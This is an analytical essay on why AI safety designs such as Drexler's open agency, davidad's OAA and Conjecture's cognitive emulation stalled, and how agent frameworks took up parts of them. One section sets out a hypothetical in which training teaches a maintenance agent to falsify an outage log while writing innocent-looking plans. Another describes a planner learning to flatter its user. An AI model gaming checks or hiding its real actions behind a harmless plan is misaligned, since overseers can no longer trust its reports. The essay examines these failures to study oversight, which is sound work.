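Drexler's open agency model is short enough that anyone can try to fill in the missing details. The example below applies it to a small software task, fixing a hospital program that reports how many hours the generators could run on the fuel in the tank. The program divides the litres left by the litres used per hour, so it crashes whenever the generators are idle and consumption is zero. The steps follow Drexler's sequence of proposing, criticising, choosing and acting, and italics mark every decision that he leaves to the builder.

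1. A person gives the planning models a goal and any limits as a prompt. *The program must show "idle" when consumption is zero and otherwise give the same answers as before. The fix may change at most ten lines.*
2. Generative models propose different plans. *Three models from different companies write two plans each, without seeing one another's. A plan consists of a short explanation and the exact lines to change.*
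3. Independent critics evaluate the plans. *Two further models read every plan. An objection from either one removes it.*
4. People choose a plan or ask for a revision. *The engineer on duty decides and may ask for one revision. If no plan survives, a programmer does the job.*
5. A separate agent carries out the plan, with a budget and a schedule. *It works on a copy of the program, has ten minutes and two dollars to spend, and stops if it cannot make the change exactly as written.*
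6. Independent monitoring guides any further revision. *Ordinary software runs the last 500 fuel readings through the new program. The job passes if every reading with consumption above zero gives the old answer and every reading of zero gives "idle". If it fails, the engineer gets the results and starts again.*

This small repair takes about twenty decisions, and the list still does not cover a broken sensor that reports a negative number. Most of the decisions are easy, and changing the budget from two dollars to three would not affect safety. The choice of rule for handling objections would. Suppose each of the two critics independently objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones.

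| Rule | Bad plans that reach the engineer | Good plans that reach the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| One objection removes a plan | 4% | 64% |
| Two objections remove a plan | 36% | 96% |

Both systems propose, criticise, choose and act, but one approves nine times as many bad plans as the other. Drexler expected the design to be safe partly because its critics would catch mistakes, but whether they do depends on a rule he did not specify.

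The specification uses existing models without further training. If a builder did want to train the planners, Drexler's 2019 report has a useful rule for systems that give advice. Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 if the engineer uses it, and the engineer uses half of such plans. A flattering plan is worth only 7, but the engineer uses 90% of those. A planner that training rewards for overall results learns to flatter, since 0.9 × 7 is 6.3 and 0.5 × 10 is only 5. Drexler proposed judging a plan $a$ by the result expected if someone follows it,

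$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

where $U$ is the value of the outcome. This leaves out the chance that anyone accepts the plan, so the honest plan wins by 10 to 7 and the planner gains nothing from persuasion. Builders would still need some way to estimate the value of plans that nobody has tried.

A competent programmer could write a specification like this in an afternoon and have it running within days, so vagueness is a poor explanation for the lack of attempts at open agency. Choosing a first task is a bigger obstacle. A single agent could probably repair the fuel program just as well, so success would be little evidence for open agency. Planning the hospital's entire power supply would be a fairer test, but it would require far more than twenty decisions, and the team might wait years to learn whether the plan was good.

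### Loose ideas that people did build

Vagueness alone does not stop people from building a design. Early language-model agents started from ideas at least as vague as Drexler's. AutoGPT, released at the end of March 2023, was based on little more than the idea that a language model could prompt itself in a loop, and it became popular within weeks.

The obvious reply is that people could try those ideas in days on a model that already existed. If a vague idea has many possible readings and a fraction $p$ of them work, a builder who tries readings at random needs $1/p$ attempts on average. With a cost of $c$ per attempt, the expected cost is

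$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose one in twenty readings of a vague design works. The builder succeeds after about 40 days if each attempt takes two days, and after ten years if each takes six months. Trial and error can fix a vague description quickly when attempts are short, but very slowly when each one needs a new world-model.

This reply defends the explanation successfully for OAA, where a precise description would save years, but not for open agency, since Drexler's sequence ran on the same models as AutoGPT and was about as easy to try. Cognitive emulation is an intermediate case. Programmers could have connected a language model to some readable code in a few days, but the formula works only if builders can recognise success, and Conjecture had given outsiders no practical way to do so.

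Success is harder to recognise for all of these designs than it was for early agents, because the main benefit of these designs is safety. An agent that books a flight has visibly done something new, even if it fails the next nine times, and a hobbyist can post a video of that one success. Testing whether a design is safer means measuring how rarely it fails. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one job in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 jobs in a row without a failure, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05. Few people would run that many jobs to test someone else's idea.

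Neglect may also partly explain the vagueness. Teams fill in details as they work, and the ARIA programme that followed OAA had several years of paid research to do this. CAIS had no such programme, so it still has the gaps Drexler left in 2019. This makes the comparison between OAA and CAIS weaker evidence than it looks, because some of OAA's precision came after the funding. But the list of components and the proof requirement were already in davidad's first post, before anyone else had joined him.

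### Forecast or blueprint

CAIS was partly a forecast, so it may be unfair to expect a training method or a first task from it. If companies were going to provide AI as services anyway, nobody needed to set up a team to build CAIS, and the absence of such a team is not evidence against it.

CAIS has a mixed record as a forecast. Drexler expected AI to do a growing share of AI research, with developers testing stable versions and replacing them with better ones, which describes current practice well. He was less accurate about general models. He expected diminishing returns from making one system cover all of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalisation on that scale could mean. Companies now sell single models that write software, translate, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

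The forecast is also hard to refute. Drexler called the services model "extraordinarily flexible" and counted agents among the products services could supply. An agent that spends a month planning and installing the hospital's power supply, with a budget and a deadline, could pass as a service. Many arrangements that worried other researchers could too, so the spread of "AI services" in this broad sense does little to confirm his view.

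Drexler also made recommendations, and it is fair to ask for more detail about them. He argued that deliberately keeping to the services pattern would make AI safer without giving up much, and that companies would adopt a safety strategy more readily if it suited what they were already doing. These recommendations did not need a full design, but they did need rules that an inspector could check, as a building code has. For example, a rule might forbid any system that serves customers from training its own successor. Drexler came close to such a rule when he advised keeping development separate from application, and he gave a section of the report to directions for interim safety guidelines. But he did not turn the pattern as a whole into rules that a company could clearly break.

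In the afterword, Drexler hoped that CAIS would "merge into the background of assumptions" behind people's thinking about AI, so he may not have intended it as a plan for anyone to build. Ideas that spread this way rarely get credit, and the people CAIS influenced most could be programmers who have never heard of it.

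## Ideas taken up in agent software

If programmers who have never heard of Drexler are building his services, the designs did not really stall. Agent software took over their ideas without adopting any of the designs as a whole. Drexler comes close to this view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, online by January 2026, he wrote that AI systems made of many components had "become dominant" and that his framework had "anticipated this direction". That month, in his newsletter *Import AI 441* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

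Anticipating something is different from causing it, and "absorbed" can mean several things:

- **Direct influence:** the people who built agent software had read the proposals, or learned of them from someone who had, and used them.
- **Independent reinvention:** they reached the same design by another route, as two hospitals might each decide that the engineer who repairs a generator should not also sign off the repair.
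- **Surface resemblance:** the software has similar parts that do a different job. It may have a component called a critic that looks for programming errors, while Drexler wanted critics to catch bad plans.

An idea in agent software may have been borrowed from an earlier proposal or developed independently. A surface resemblance is consistent with either, because developers can borrow an idea without keeping its original purpose.

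### Dates and citations

In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a loop in which a language model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and then writes the next thought. Many later agents used this loop. The paper appeared two months before davidad's OAA post and several months before Conjecture described cognitive emulation, so of the finished proposals only CAIS could have influenced it.

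Yao and colleagues cited the psychologist Lev Vygotsky on thinking and speech, and two systems from 2022 that used language models to plan for robots, but they did not cite CAIS. One of these systems, SayCan, used a language model to suggest actions and a second model to rank them by what the robot could do in its surroundings. Robotics researchers were therefore already separating proposing actions from judging them.

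AutoGen and MetaGPT, two frameworks for running several agents together, came out in August 2023, when all four designs were already public. Neither paper cites Drexler, davidad or Conjecture, though both cite other work on the dangers or long-run future of AI. *AutoGen* (2023) cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), and *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) cites I. J. Good's 1965 essay on the first "ultraintelligent machine". *MetaGPT* draws on books about human teams and the manifesto for agile software development for its idea of giving agents roles.

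Missing citations are imperfect evidence, because ideas can spread without being cited. Suppose a paper that took an idea directly from Drexler would have a 60% chance of citing him. The chance that all three papers would omit him is then only about 6% (0.4³). If the idea had instead reached them through colleagues and online discussion, and each had only a 10% chance of citing him, the chance that all three would omit him rises to 73% (0.9³). The missing citations are therefore strong evidence against direct borrowing, but hardly any evidence against the diffuse influence that Drexler hoped for in 2019.

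Both sides also had an obvious common source in human organisations. Drexler has written that dividing work among roles is nothing new, since every large human project does it, and his favourite examples are institutions that plan, decide, act and review. Hong and colleagues modelled their agents on a software company. Each side could have copied human organisations without copying the other, so independent reinvention best explains most of the similarity.

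### From Role Architectures to multi-agent products

Drexler applied open agency to language models in *Role Architectures* (2023). He argued that a language model can play many roles, so developers can give it a narrow one, with set inputs and a set range of actions. They need the model to behave well only in that role, which is much easier than making it behave well in every conversation with the public. He also wanted work divided into episodes, with each task starting from the same fixed model and carrying over only memory that people could audit. The model could also help design the roles.

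Drexler published this within about a week of AutoGPT's release on 30 March 2023, and other forum posts were linking to his by 4 April, so AutoGPT's developer cannot have learned much from it. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), which gave agents roles and had them complete tasks by talking to one another, came out on 21 March and cannot have drawn much on it either. If anything, existing software influenced Drexler, who pointed his readers to LangChain, a toolkit from 2022 for chaining calls to language models, as an example of the kind of software he meant.

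AutoGPT broke a goal into smaller tasks and worked through them with tools such as a web browser. Its popularity made some safety researchers hopeful. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) compared it with ACT-R, a psychological model of the human mind in which one component selects each mental step. Together, AutoGPT and two similar systems had versions of all of ACT-R's components, with a language model choosing the next step.

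In May 2023, Brendon Wong's *Notes on the importance and implementation of safety first* called for agent architectures that put safety first. It listed Drexler's article and davidad's project among existing work, and Wong said he was building an open agency himself from components that already existed. The influence was direct but very small in scale. Forum readers gave his post 3 points and a longer appeal in August 13 points, while Drexler's own review of CAIS, published that July, got 118.

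The August appeal also described AutoGPT as a very basic architecture that happened to have some safe features, because people could read the text that passed between its parts. But according to the appeal, AutoGPT planned and acted in one continuous loop, with almost no oversight from any other system. The people who knew Drexler's and davidad's proposals best did not think the popular agents had implemented them.

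Two years later Drexler was more satisfied. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) he described systems in which one general model directs many specialised ones. His best example was Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model draws on 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Another system, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used several agents to develop training methods for scientific tasks. Drexler said he had anticipated this development in 2019, though he'd had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become.

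Drexler's evidence that the whole industry had moved this way is weaker. He supported the claim that compound systems are dominant by quoting a 2024 article in which AI researchers at Berkeley said only that the best results "increasingly" came from such systems. His survey of companies is a passage that Claude wrote from another AI system's report. He reproduced it without checking it and told readers not to cite its details as facts. He thought that even noisy signals meant something when they all pointed the same way, which is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the industry's work compound systems do.

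### Inside a team of agents

MetaGPT is still used as a model of how agents can work together. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks*, a survey from March 2026, presents it as an example of agents acting as a coordinated team.

1. A product manager agent turns the request into written requirements. The program must test each generator once a month, never test two at once and keep a record of the results.
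2. An architect agent designs the program and decides what its parts will pass to one another.
3. A project manager agent divides the design into jobs.
4. Engineer agents write the code. The framework runs it and gives them any error messages, so that they can correct it.
5. A tester agent checks the finished program.

The agents exchange documents with fixed fields through a shared pool, and each agent receives only the kinds of document it needs. According to the survey, this produces far fewer invented facts and contradictions than letting agents talk freely.

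Much of this would suit an open agency. The work has stages, each stage produces a document that people can read, and one agent writes the code while another checks it. But there is only one set of requirements and one design. If the product manager agent omits the rule that nobody may test a generator during surgery, every later agent works from the same incomplete document. The program could then pass all its checks and still start a test during an operation. Drexler's model gives people more chances to notice the omission, because they compare rival plans before anyone writes code.

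### Which features spread

Checking the open agency model one feature at a time shows the same pattern in other agent software.

| Feature | In the open agency model | In documented agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Division of tasks | Separate stages for planning, checking and acting | Common, though AutoGPT mixes planning with acting |
| Roles | Each component has a defined job | Common; central to CAMEL and MetaGPT |
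| Tools | Planners and agents can use specialised software | Common; Biomni connects hundreds |
| Separate reviewers | Critics judge whole plans | Common for checking code, less so for judging plans |
| Bounded episodes | Each task has limits and starts afresh | Mixed; time limits are common, but so is lasting memory |
| Independently built components | Different models check one another | Common for tools, much less so for models |
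| Readable plans | The next component acts on a written plan | Common |
| Human choice among plans | People compare several plans and pick one | Not a normal step in any of these systems |

The features in the first three rows are common, and they make agents more useful. Separate reviewers have spread mainly for checking code, which is also useful. The features that have spread least are mostly for safety.

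Drexler wanted a stable model that treats each task as a fresh trial, whereas Hong and colleagues saw it as a limitation that their agents forgot each project, and began to work on a remedy. Every agent reviews feedback from earlier projects before starting a new one and adjusts its own "constraint prompt", the instructions that limit what it does. The change makes sense, since a human team should learn from its past projects. But it lets each agent rewrite its own rules, which is strange if those rules are there to keep it safe.

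Independently built models are rare for a practical reason, since a company that has paid for one good general model can fill a new role by writing another prompt. Drexler expected specialists to become cheaper. The cost of training a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more data:

$$C \propto N^2$$

A budget that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, for ten times as many parameters in total. This calculation leaves out the work people would have to do to choose the specialities, gather the data and test the results. Drexler said this work was the reason there had been few such systems, and he expected AI assistants to reduce it. In the meantime, the same model often serves as both planner and critic, so the two share blind spots.

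Human choice is missing because most of these engineers divided up the work to need people less, whereas Drexler did so to keep people in charge of it. Li and colleagues wanted agents to cooperate on their own because guiding a chat model by hand is slow and difficult. *MetaGPT* has a column for human corrections and treats them as a drawback. *AutoGen* reports as one benefit that users of a supply-chain tool had to step in a third to a fifth as often.

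Exceptions include AutoGen, which lets a person join the agents' conversation, and some versions of the AutoGPT approach, which can ask for approval before every action. But approving actions is very different from choosing a plan, because an engineer who approves 200 actions one by one never sees an alternative plan that might have needed only 20.

### What the early experiments measured

The first multi-agent frameworks came with tests of whether several agents did better than one. The tests used models from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the results are still useful evidence of where the gains came from.

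AutoGen's clearest test used OptiGuide, a tool that answers questions about supply chains. A user might ask what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from one supplier to one roastery. An agent called the Commander passes the question to a Writer, which writes code to answer it. The Commander shows the code to a Safeguard. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and asks the Writer to explain the result. If the Safeguard raises an alarm, the code goes back to the Writer with an explanation, and the cycle repeats until there is an answer or time runs out.

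The researchers compared this arrangement with a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety. They used 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, and measured how well each arrangement spotted the unsafe code. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that were right) with recall $R$ (the share of unsafe tasks that set off an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

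Separating the roles raised the score by 35% with GPT-3.5 but by only 8% with the stronger GPT-4. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if stronger models gain less from a separate checker, engineers who care only about performance will have less reason to keep one as models improve.

The F1 score is also a poor guide to safety. A checker that flagged all 50 unsafe tasks and 12 safe ones would score about 0.89. So would a checker that flagged only 40 of the unsafe tasks and no safe ones, even though it would let ten pieces of unsafe code run.

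Another test put agents in a simulated household, where they had to find and use objects. A pair of agents, one planning and the other carrying out the plans, did about as well as a single agent using ReAct. Both systems sometimes got stuck repeating the same mistake. Adding a third agent, which supplied common-sense facts at the first signs of this, raised performance by about 15% on average. One such fact was that an object must be found before it can be examined. The improvement therefore came from giving the planner information it had failed to use rather than from separating planning from acting.

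Hong and colleagues used two small programming tasks to measure what each role added to MetaGPT. They rated whether the program ran properly, with 4 as the best score.

| Agents | Cost | Human corrections | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $0.92 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer and product manager | $1.06 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | $1.20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All four, with the project manager | $1.39 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

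The full team cost about half as much again as the lone engineer and needed a quarter of the corrections. At about six cents per correction avoided, that is a good bargain. But the lone engineer was not tested with the same $1.39 to spend on second drafts, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the roles and how much from the extra work. In a separate comparison, letting MetaGPT run its code and learn from the errors cut the average number of human corrections from 2.25 to 0.83, though a single agent can also run its own code.

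These tests measured finished tasks, cost and human effort, and commercial developers will choose designs on the same grounds. None of the tests measured whether dividing the work kept a serious mistake by one component from becoming a disaster, which is what Drexler wanted it to do. If a single agent reaches the same score for less money, developers have every reason to drop the extra roles, even where those roles would have made a rare disaster less likely.

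### Planning moves into the weights

Agent software seemed to have gained a safety feature, readable plans, without extra effort. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this made language agents safer than earlier ideas of AI, because people give them goals in ordinary language and the software stores those goals as text anyone can read. How widely this argument applies depends on what makes the system act like an agent.

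A scaffold can make a model act as an agent by giving it a goal, asking for a plan and turning each step into a new prompt. An engineer can then read the plan and change the goal by editing a line. Training can also make a model an agent by selecting for success at long tasks. In that case, the planning habits, and perhaps a goal, are somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model may also imitate a scheming character from a novel, but that is unlikely to make it a competent agent. Some safety researchers concluded in 2023 that developers should put agency into scaffolds and avoid training models hard for success at long, open-ended tasks.

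Reinforcement learning moves planning out of the scaffold and into the model's weights. Builders of early agents used prompts to tell the model to list the subtasks, pick one, carry it out and check the result. A company can instead train the model on thousands of whole tasks, scoring the finished work and adjusting the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The model learns to plan and check without a prompt for each step, so the builder can delete those prompts. The scaffold may then contain little more than the tools, a time limit and an instruction to do the job, and reading it reveals almost nothing about how the agent will go about the work.

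The model may still write out a plan, but the training does not make the plan honest. In the simplest version, the trainer keeps the attempts that succeeded and trains the model to imitate them. Take the maintenance agent that learns to keep the hospital's outage log empty, and suppose that at first it edits the log in 1% of attempts and makes honest repairs in the rest. Editing gets a good score 90% of the time, and repairs get one 70% of the time. If $p_t$ is the share of attempts in round $t$ that edit the log, then

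$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{0.9}{0.7} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

After 19 rounds, more than half of all attempts edit the log. Suppose the attempts that edited the log happened to begin with "Service the second generator". The trainer kept those words along with the edits, so the model learns to write an innocent plan and then edit the log. An engineer who reads only the plans will see nothing wrong.

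Even without this kind of training, the written reasoning may matter less than it seems to. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that varied the thoughts and the worked examples in the prompt. Performance depended mostly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on mixing reasoning with action or on what the reasoning said, and changes as small as using synonyms could disrupt it. ReAct's best version succeeded at 71% of the household tasks, against 45% for the best version that acted without writing any thoughts, but this gap may be weaker evidence than it appears that the thoughts were guiding the actions.

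Yet changing the model's thoughts can change what it does, because it reads them before it acts. Yao and colleagues showed that a person could rescue a failing attempt by editing two thoughts, one of which contained an invented fact. But the thoughts may not contain everything that affects the model's actions, so an inspector can't rely on them to rule out a hidden reason.

Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that training will keep replacing hand-written workflows. Drexler's *Role Architectures* argues that the lesson covers how to build and train a model, not how to organise its work afterwards. One model can be good at everything and still do different jobs from different prompts. That distinction is fair if training ends before the workflow begins, but much weaker when companies train a model on the complete job, because the model then learns the workflow too.

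In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler also predicted that models will come to exchange lists of numbers directly instead of text, since the numbers can carry more information. He has argued elsewhere that this is acceptable while models are working out a plan, provided that the finished plan is clear enough for people and other systems to judge. This preserves review of the plan, the step he cares about most, but gives up much of the readable record that attracted people to language agents in 2023.

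Even when a scaffold no longer shows what an agent is thinking, it can still limit what the agent does. If the software gives the maintenance agent no permission to change the outage log, the agent cannot edit it through that software, even if its plan looks harmless. This use of scaffolds is closer to the 2019 version of Drexler's argument, in which people control opaque services by restricting their information, resources and outputs. Somebody has to choose the restrictions and keep them in place when they slow the agent down.

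### Whether absorption explains the stall

If agent software adopted these ideas so fully that it removed the reason for a separate programme, that could explain why there wasn't one. Anyone who wanted to build an open agency in 2024 could download AutoGen, which had cut OptiGuide's main workflow from more than 430 lines of code to 100. Because free software already provided planners, critics and actors, a funder might well have asked what was new about them, and a researcher would have had trouble publishing the arrangement as a discovery.

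The timing fits open agency well, since the popular agents arrived within weeks of Drexler's 2023 articles. But CAIS had been public for more than three years before ReAct, so its lack of traction in those years needs another explanation.

The explanation that agent software made these designs redundant hardly applies to OAA. None of the agent frameworks requires a proof that an action is acceptable, as OAA does, and OAA is the design that did get a funded programme. Agents resemble cognitive emulation mostly on the surface. They write out steps that look like human reasoning, but Conjecture wanted the readable steps to be what actually produced the answer. Here, too, the design borrowed from agent software, since Leahy and Alfour modelled part of their roadmap on Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4.

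Even for open agency, the explanation covers only half of the design. Engineers had good commercial reasons to build the task division, roles and tools without a safety programme. They had much less reason to build independent critics for whole plans or to make people choose among rival plans, and those features are still mostly missing. A programme to build and test them would have had plenty to do in 2024, but it might have struggled to get started because popular agents looked enough like the design for people to think the work was already done. This is plausible, but no funder or researcher is known to have given it as a reason, whereas ARIA said openly that general models had overtaken its machine-learning team.

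If any software with several parts counts as an adoption of Drexler's idea, almost nothing could show that the idea had failed. A stricter test is whether agent software would look different if he had never written about AI. MetaGPT's agents would still have the job titles of a software company, and ReAct would still alternate between thinking and acting. Drexler deserves credit for correctly forecasting the division of work when many safety researchers were picturing a single agent. The part of his proposal that depended on persuading people was to keep human choice and independent checking even when they had drawbacks, and agent software has adopted that part least.

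## Publishing from a small organisation

Comparing several plans takes an engineer longer than letting an agent do the job, so a company would want good evidence that the extra work prevents disasters. Somebody has to gather and publish that evidence, and most of the people who cared about these designs worked in small organisations.

Small size could hold a design back in several ways. A group may lack the staff and computing power to produce work worth publishing, especially if its design is so unusual that no existing system is accepted as a baseline for comparison. It may also have good work but keep it secret, or publish it on a forum or website that few engineers read. Money would help pay for staff and computers, but it wouldn't make a secretive group publish or bring engineers to an obscure website.

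### The institute behind CAIS

Drexler published CAIS through the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The institute's *Archived Papers* lists CAIS as the first technical report of 2019. A technical report does not need to be accepted by a journal or conference, so Drexler was free to write at length about systems that did not exist yet. But engineers who follow their field through conferences may never come across the report.

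The format of CAIS looks like a choice, since the institute was large enough to publish elsewhere. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that it had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Its researchers regularly published at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that there was real science in AI safety. Drexler also co-authored a 2021 article in the journal *Astrobiology* on how rare intelligent life may be. But the institute's culture played down what Sandberg called "the normal academic game", and a long report suited that culture.

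The institute had money when CAIS came out, as Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had granted it £13.3 million in 2018. Much of this stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had little capacity to process new hires. From 2020 the faculty also froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

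The freeze would have made it very hard to recruit a CAIS team after 2020, even with a willing donor. It does not explain why nobody formed one in 2019, when researchers could set up their own groups with wide autonomy. The institute's AI governance programme began in 2017, grew into its largest team and left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation. CAIS never had such a group, although it came from the same institute and could have sought money from the same funders.

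According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". The university's statement, which *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces, called the decision difficult but gave no reason. Sandberg complained of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he admitted that the institute had neglected its relationship with the faculty and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university. He had worked there for many years, so his account mainly gives the institute's side.

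The closure came more than five years after CAIS, so it cannot explain the report's early reception. Drexler kept writing about AI afterwards, and the report is still online. Sandberg called it influential and thought it had anticipated many later developments in AI. If he is right, the report reached its intended readers but lacked a team to build on it.

### From a forum post to a paper

OAA first appeared even less formally, as a forum post. In May 2024 davidad and 16 co-authors, including Bengio, followed it with an academic paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which covers a family of designs like OAA.

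The British government had launched Safeguarded AI a month earlier, so the published paper cannot have helped the programme get funded. The paper was probably more useful for reaching computer scientists who would never read LessWrong. Several of its authors were well-known professors, which gave these readers a reason to take the idea seriously.

The paper also shows that researchers can publish on a new architecture without building it. It sets out a framework and compares ways of filling in each part, which requires neither a large computer nor a baseline. Drexler could have written a paper of this kind about CAIS. A lack of resources does prevent anyone from publishing tests of a complete OAA system, because nobody has the world-model it needs, but this would stop a large company as well as a small one.

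### What Conjecture kept secret

Conjecture made secrecy a formal policy seven months before it announced cognitive emulation. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered information that could help anyone build more capable AI sooner, such as code that trains networks faster. The policy covered even Conjecture's interest in a published technique for faster training, because disclosing that interest might draw other people's attention to the technique.

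The company sorted its projects into three levels of secrecy. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, agreed groups could discuss a private one, and anyone could hear about a public one. A new project started as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything, while other employees learned only what they needed for their work.

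Conjecture justified this with a calculation. If each of $n$ people independently keeps every secret with probability $p$, the chance that nothing leaks is

$$p^n$$

If 30 people are each 95% reliable at keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only 21%. Even at 99% reliability, it is 74%. Telling everyone in the company would therefore probably make the secret public.

The same arithmetic shows why secret work tends to stay secret. If five people worked on a secret project, all five and the coordinator had to agree before it could move to the private level. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the project would move only 53% of the time. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chance may have been higher. Before the project could become public, all five would have to agree again, and the company also planned to require approval from a strong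 majority of trusted outsiders. The policy also told staff to discuss secret projects aloud and avoid writing about them where possible, so a team that did get permission might have had little ready to publish.

Conjecture knew that secrecy could keep useful ideas from spreading. It wrote in its policy that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and that the value of such ideas lies in sharing them. Tracking each idea separately would be too much work, so it accepted that keeping whole projects secret would hide more than necessary.

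A policy like this most restricts what can be published about a design for building capable AI. A method for interpreting an existing model mainly helps people understand it, whereas almost any useful detail about cognitive emulation would also help people build more capable systems. Conjecture reviewed its 2023 post under the policy. Leaving out the technical details was consistent with its fears about other companies, but it also kept outsiders from helping with the design or finding its faults.

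### The dispute over Conjecture's research

In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They considered most of its public research to be of low quality, and thought that all of Conjecture's research combined fell short of the standard for a workshop paper, which needs less novelty than a full conference paper. They complained that its posts left assumptions unclear and reported isolated observations that nobody later tested in other settings.

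The critics also thought Conjecture was publishing in the wrong place. It had no peer-reviewed articles and published mostly on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, although many academics and engineers outside AI safety knew about interpretability and could have given useful feedback. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They found cognitive emulation hard to judge without the details, and suggested that Conjecture share these with a few trusted researchers. Conjecture's policy allowed this, since a private project could include people from other organisations.

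Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece". It said the critics had attacked outdated strategies and cited private conversations in ways it could not properly answer. It agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. The critics softened their tone but stood by most of their claims, saying that more than 90% of the text was based on public information and their own views. On LessWrong the assessment drew 121 votes but had a final score of 12 points, so readers were sharply divided.

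In *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), Conjecture concluded that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It thought it had polished its work too much, partly in the hope of impressing funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. Its critics would draw nearly the opposite lesson. Conjecture promised to publish faster, even if some of the results were "stupid", except where its secrecy policy applied.

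The retrospective also suggests that the company had the means to do research. Conjecture wrote that its small engineering team had built software for running and studying language models that was comparable to that of many large industrial laboratories. This is the company's own judgement, but it assessed itself critically elsewhere in the document.

One reader who had doubts about cognitive emulation defended Conjecture's approach to research. As he understood it, the company had been starting a new project roughly every two weeks, writing up what it found and moving on unless the results looked promising. A laboratory that works this way is looking for a rare big success, so most of its projects can be expected to fail. He thought that judging it by early output would push researchers towards safe, incremental work.

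Another reader asked how funders should then decide whom to support, since anyone can claim to be looking for a rare success. The defender answered that they should judge how a laboratory chooses and runs its projects. The critics replied that they still had to look at output, and that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to spend on speculation.

A short calculation supports something in both positions. Suppose a good laboratory has a 5% chance of an important result in each two-week project, and a poor one has a 1% chance. After 17 projects, or about eight months, the good laboratory still has nothing to show with probability

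$$0.95^{17} \approx 0.42$$

and the poor one with probability $0.99^{17} \approx 0.84$. Eight months without a success is therefore twice as likely at the poor laboratory. That is real evidence, and a funder with many applicants might reasonably act on it, but it is too weak to show that the laboratory is bad.

Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders was a success, though few people could have been sure of that at the time. The critics mentioned it only in passing. They examined three other outputs in detail, choosing ones that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in the third quarter of 2022. The defender said the sparse autoencoder work had already led several independent researchers to change direction.

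### Sparse autoencoders

Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A feature might be "this text is in French" or "this is a legal document". Because of superposition, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. Anthropic published evidence for superposition in 2022. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at Conjecture, described a way to undo it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

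A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity of a larger one from a few features at a time. If $x$ is a list of numbers recording the larger network's activity at some moment, the autoencoder computes

$$c = \operatorname{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dc$$

The list $c$ gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction that stands for one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $M$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

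$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of all the features in use. The researcher chooses $\alpha$ to set the balance between them.

To see why the second term helps, consider a network with two neurons and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activity is (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could rebuild it from the first two features, with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, or from the third alone, with strength 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 1.4 in the first and 1 in the second, so training favours the single feature that was present.

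In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Sharkey and his colleagues first made up data in which they did. They created twice as many features as there were dimensions, let a few be active at a time and trained autoencoders on the result. To score an autoencoder, they found the closest learned direction $d_j$ to each true feature $f_i$ and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

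To their surprise, this simple method recovered almost all of the true features. It worked across a nearly tenfold range of $\alpha$, and even when they gave the autoencoder up to eight times as many features as it needed.

The method was less convincing on a small language model that the researchers had trained themselves. The results looked different enough from those on the invented data that they could not tell whether they had found the model's real features. They published anyway on 13 December 2022, 20 days after the company had promised to publish faster, and said they were publishing early so that others could build on the work.

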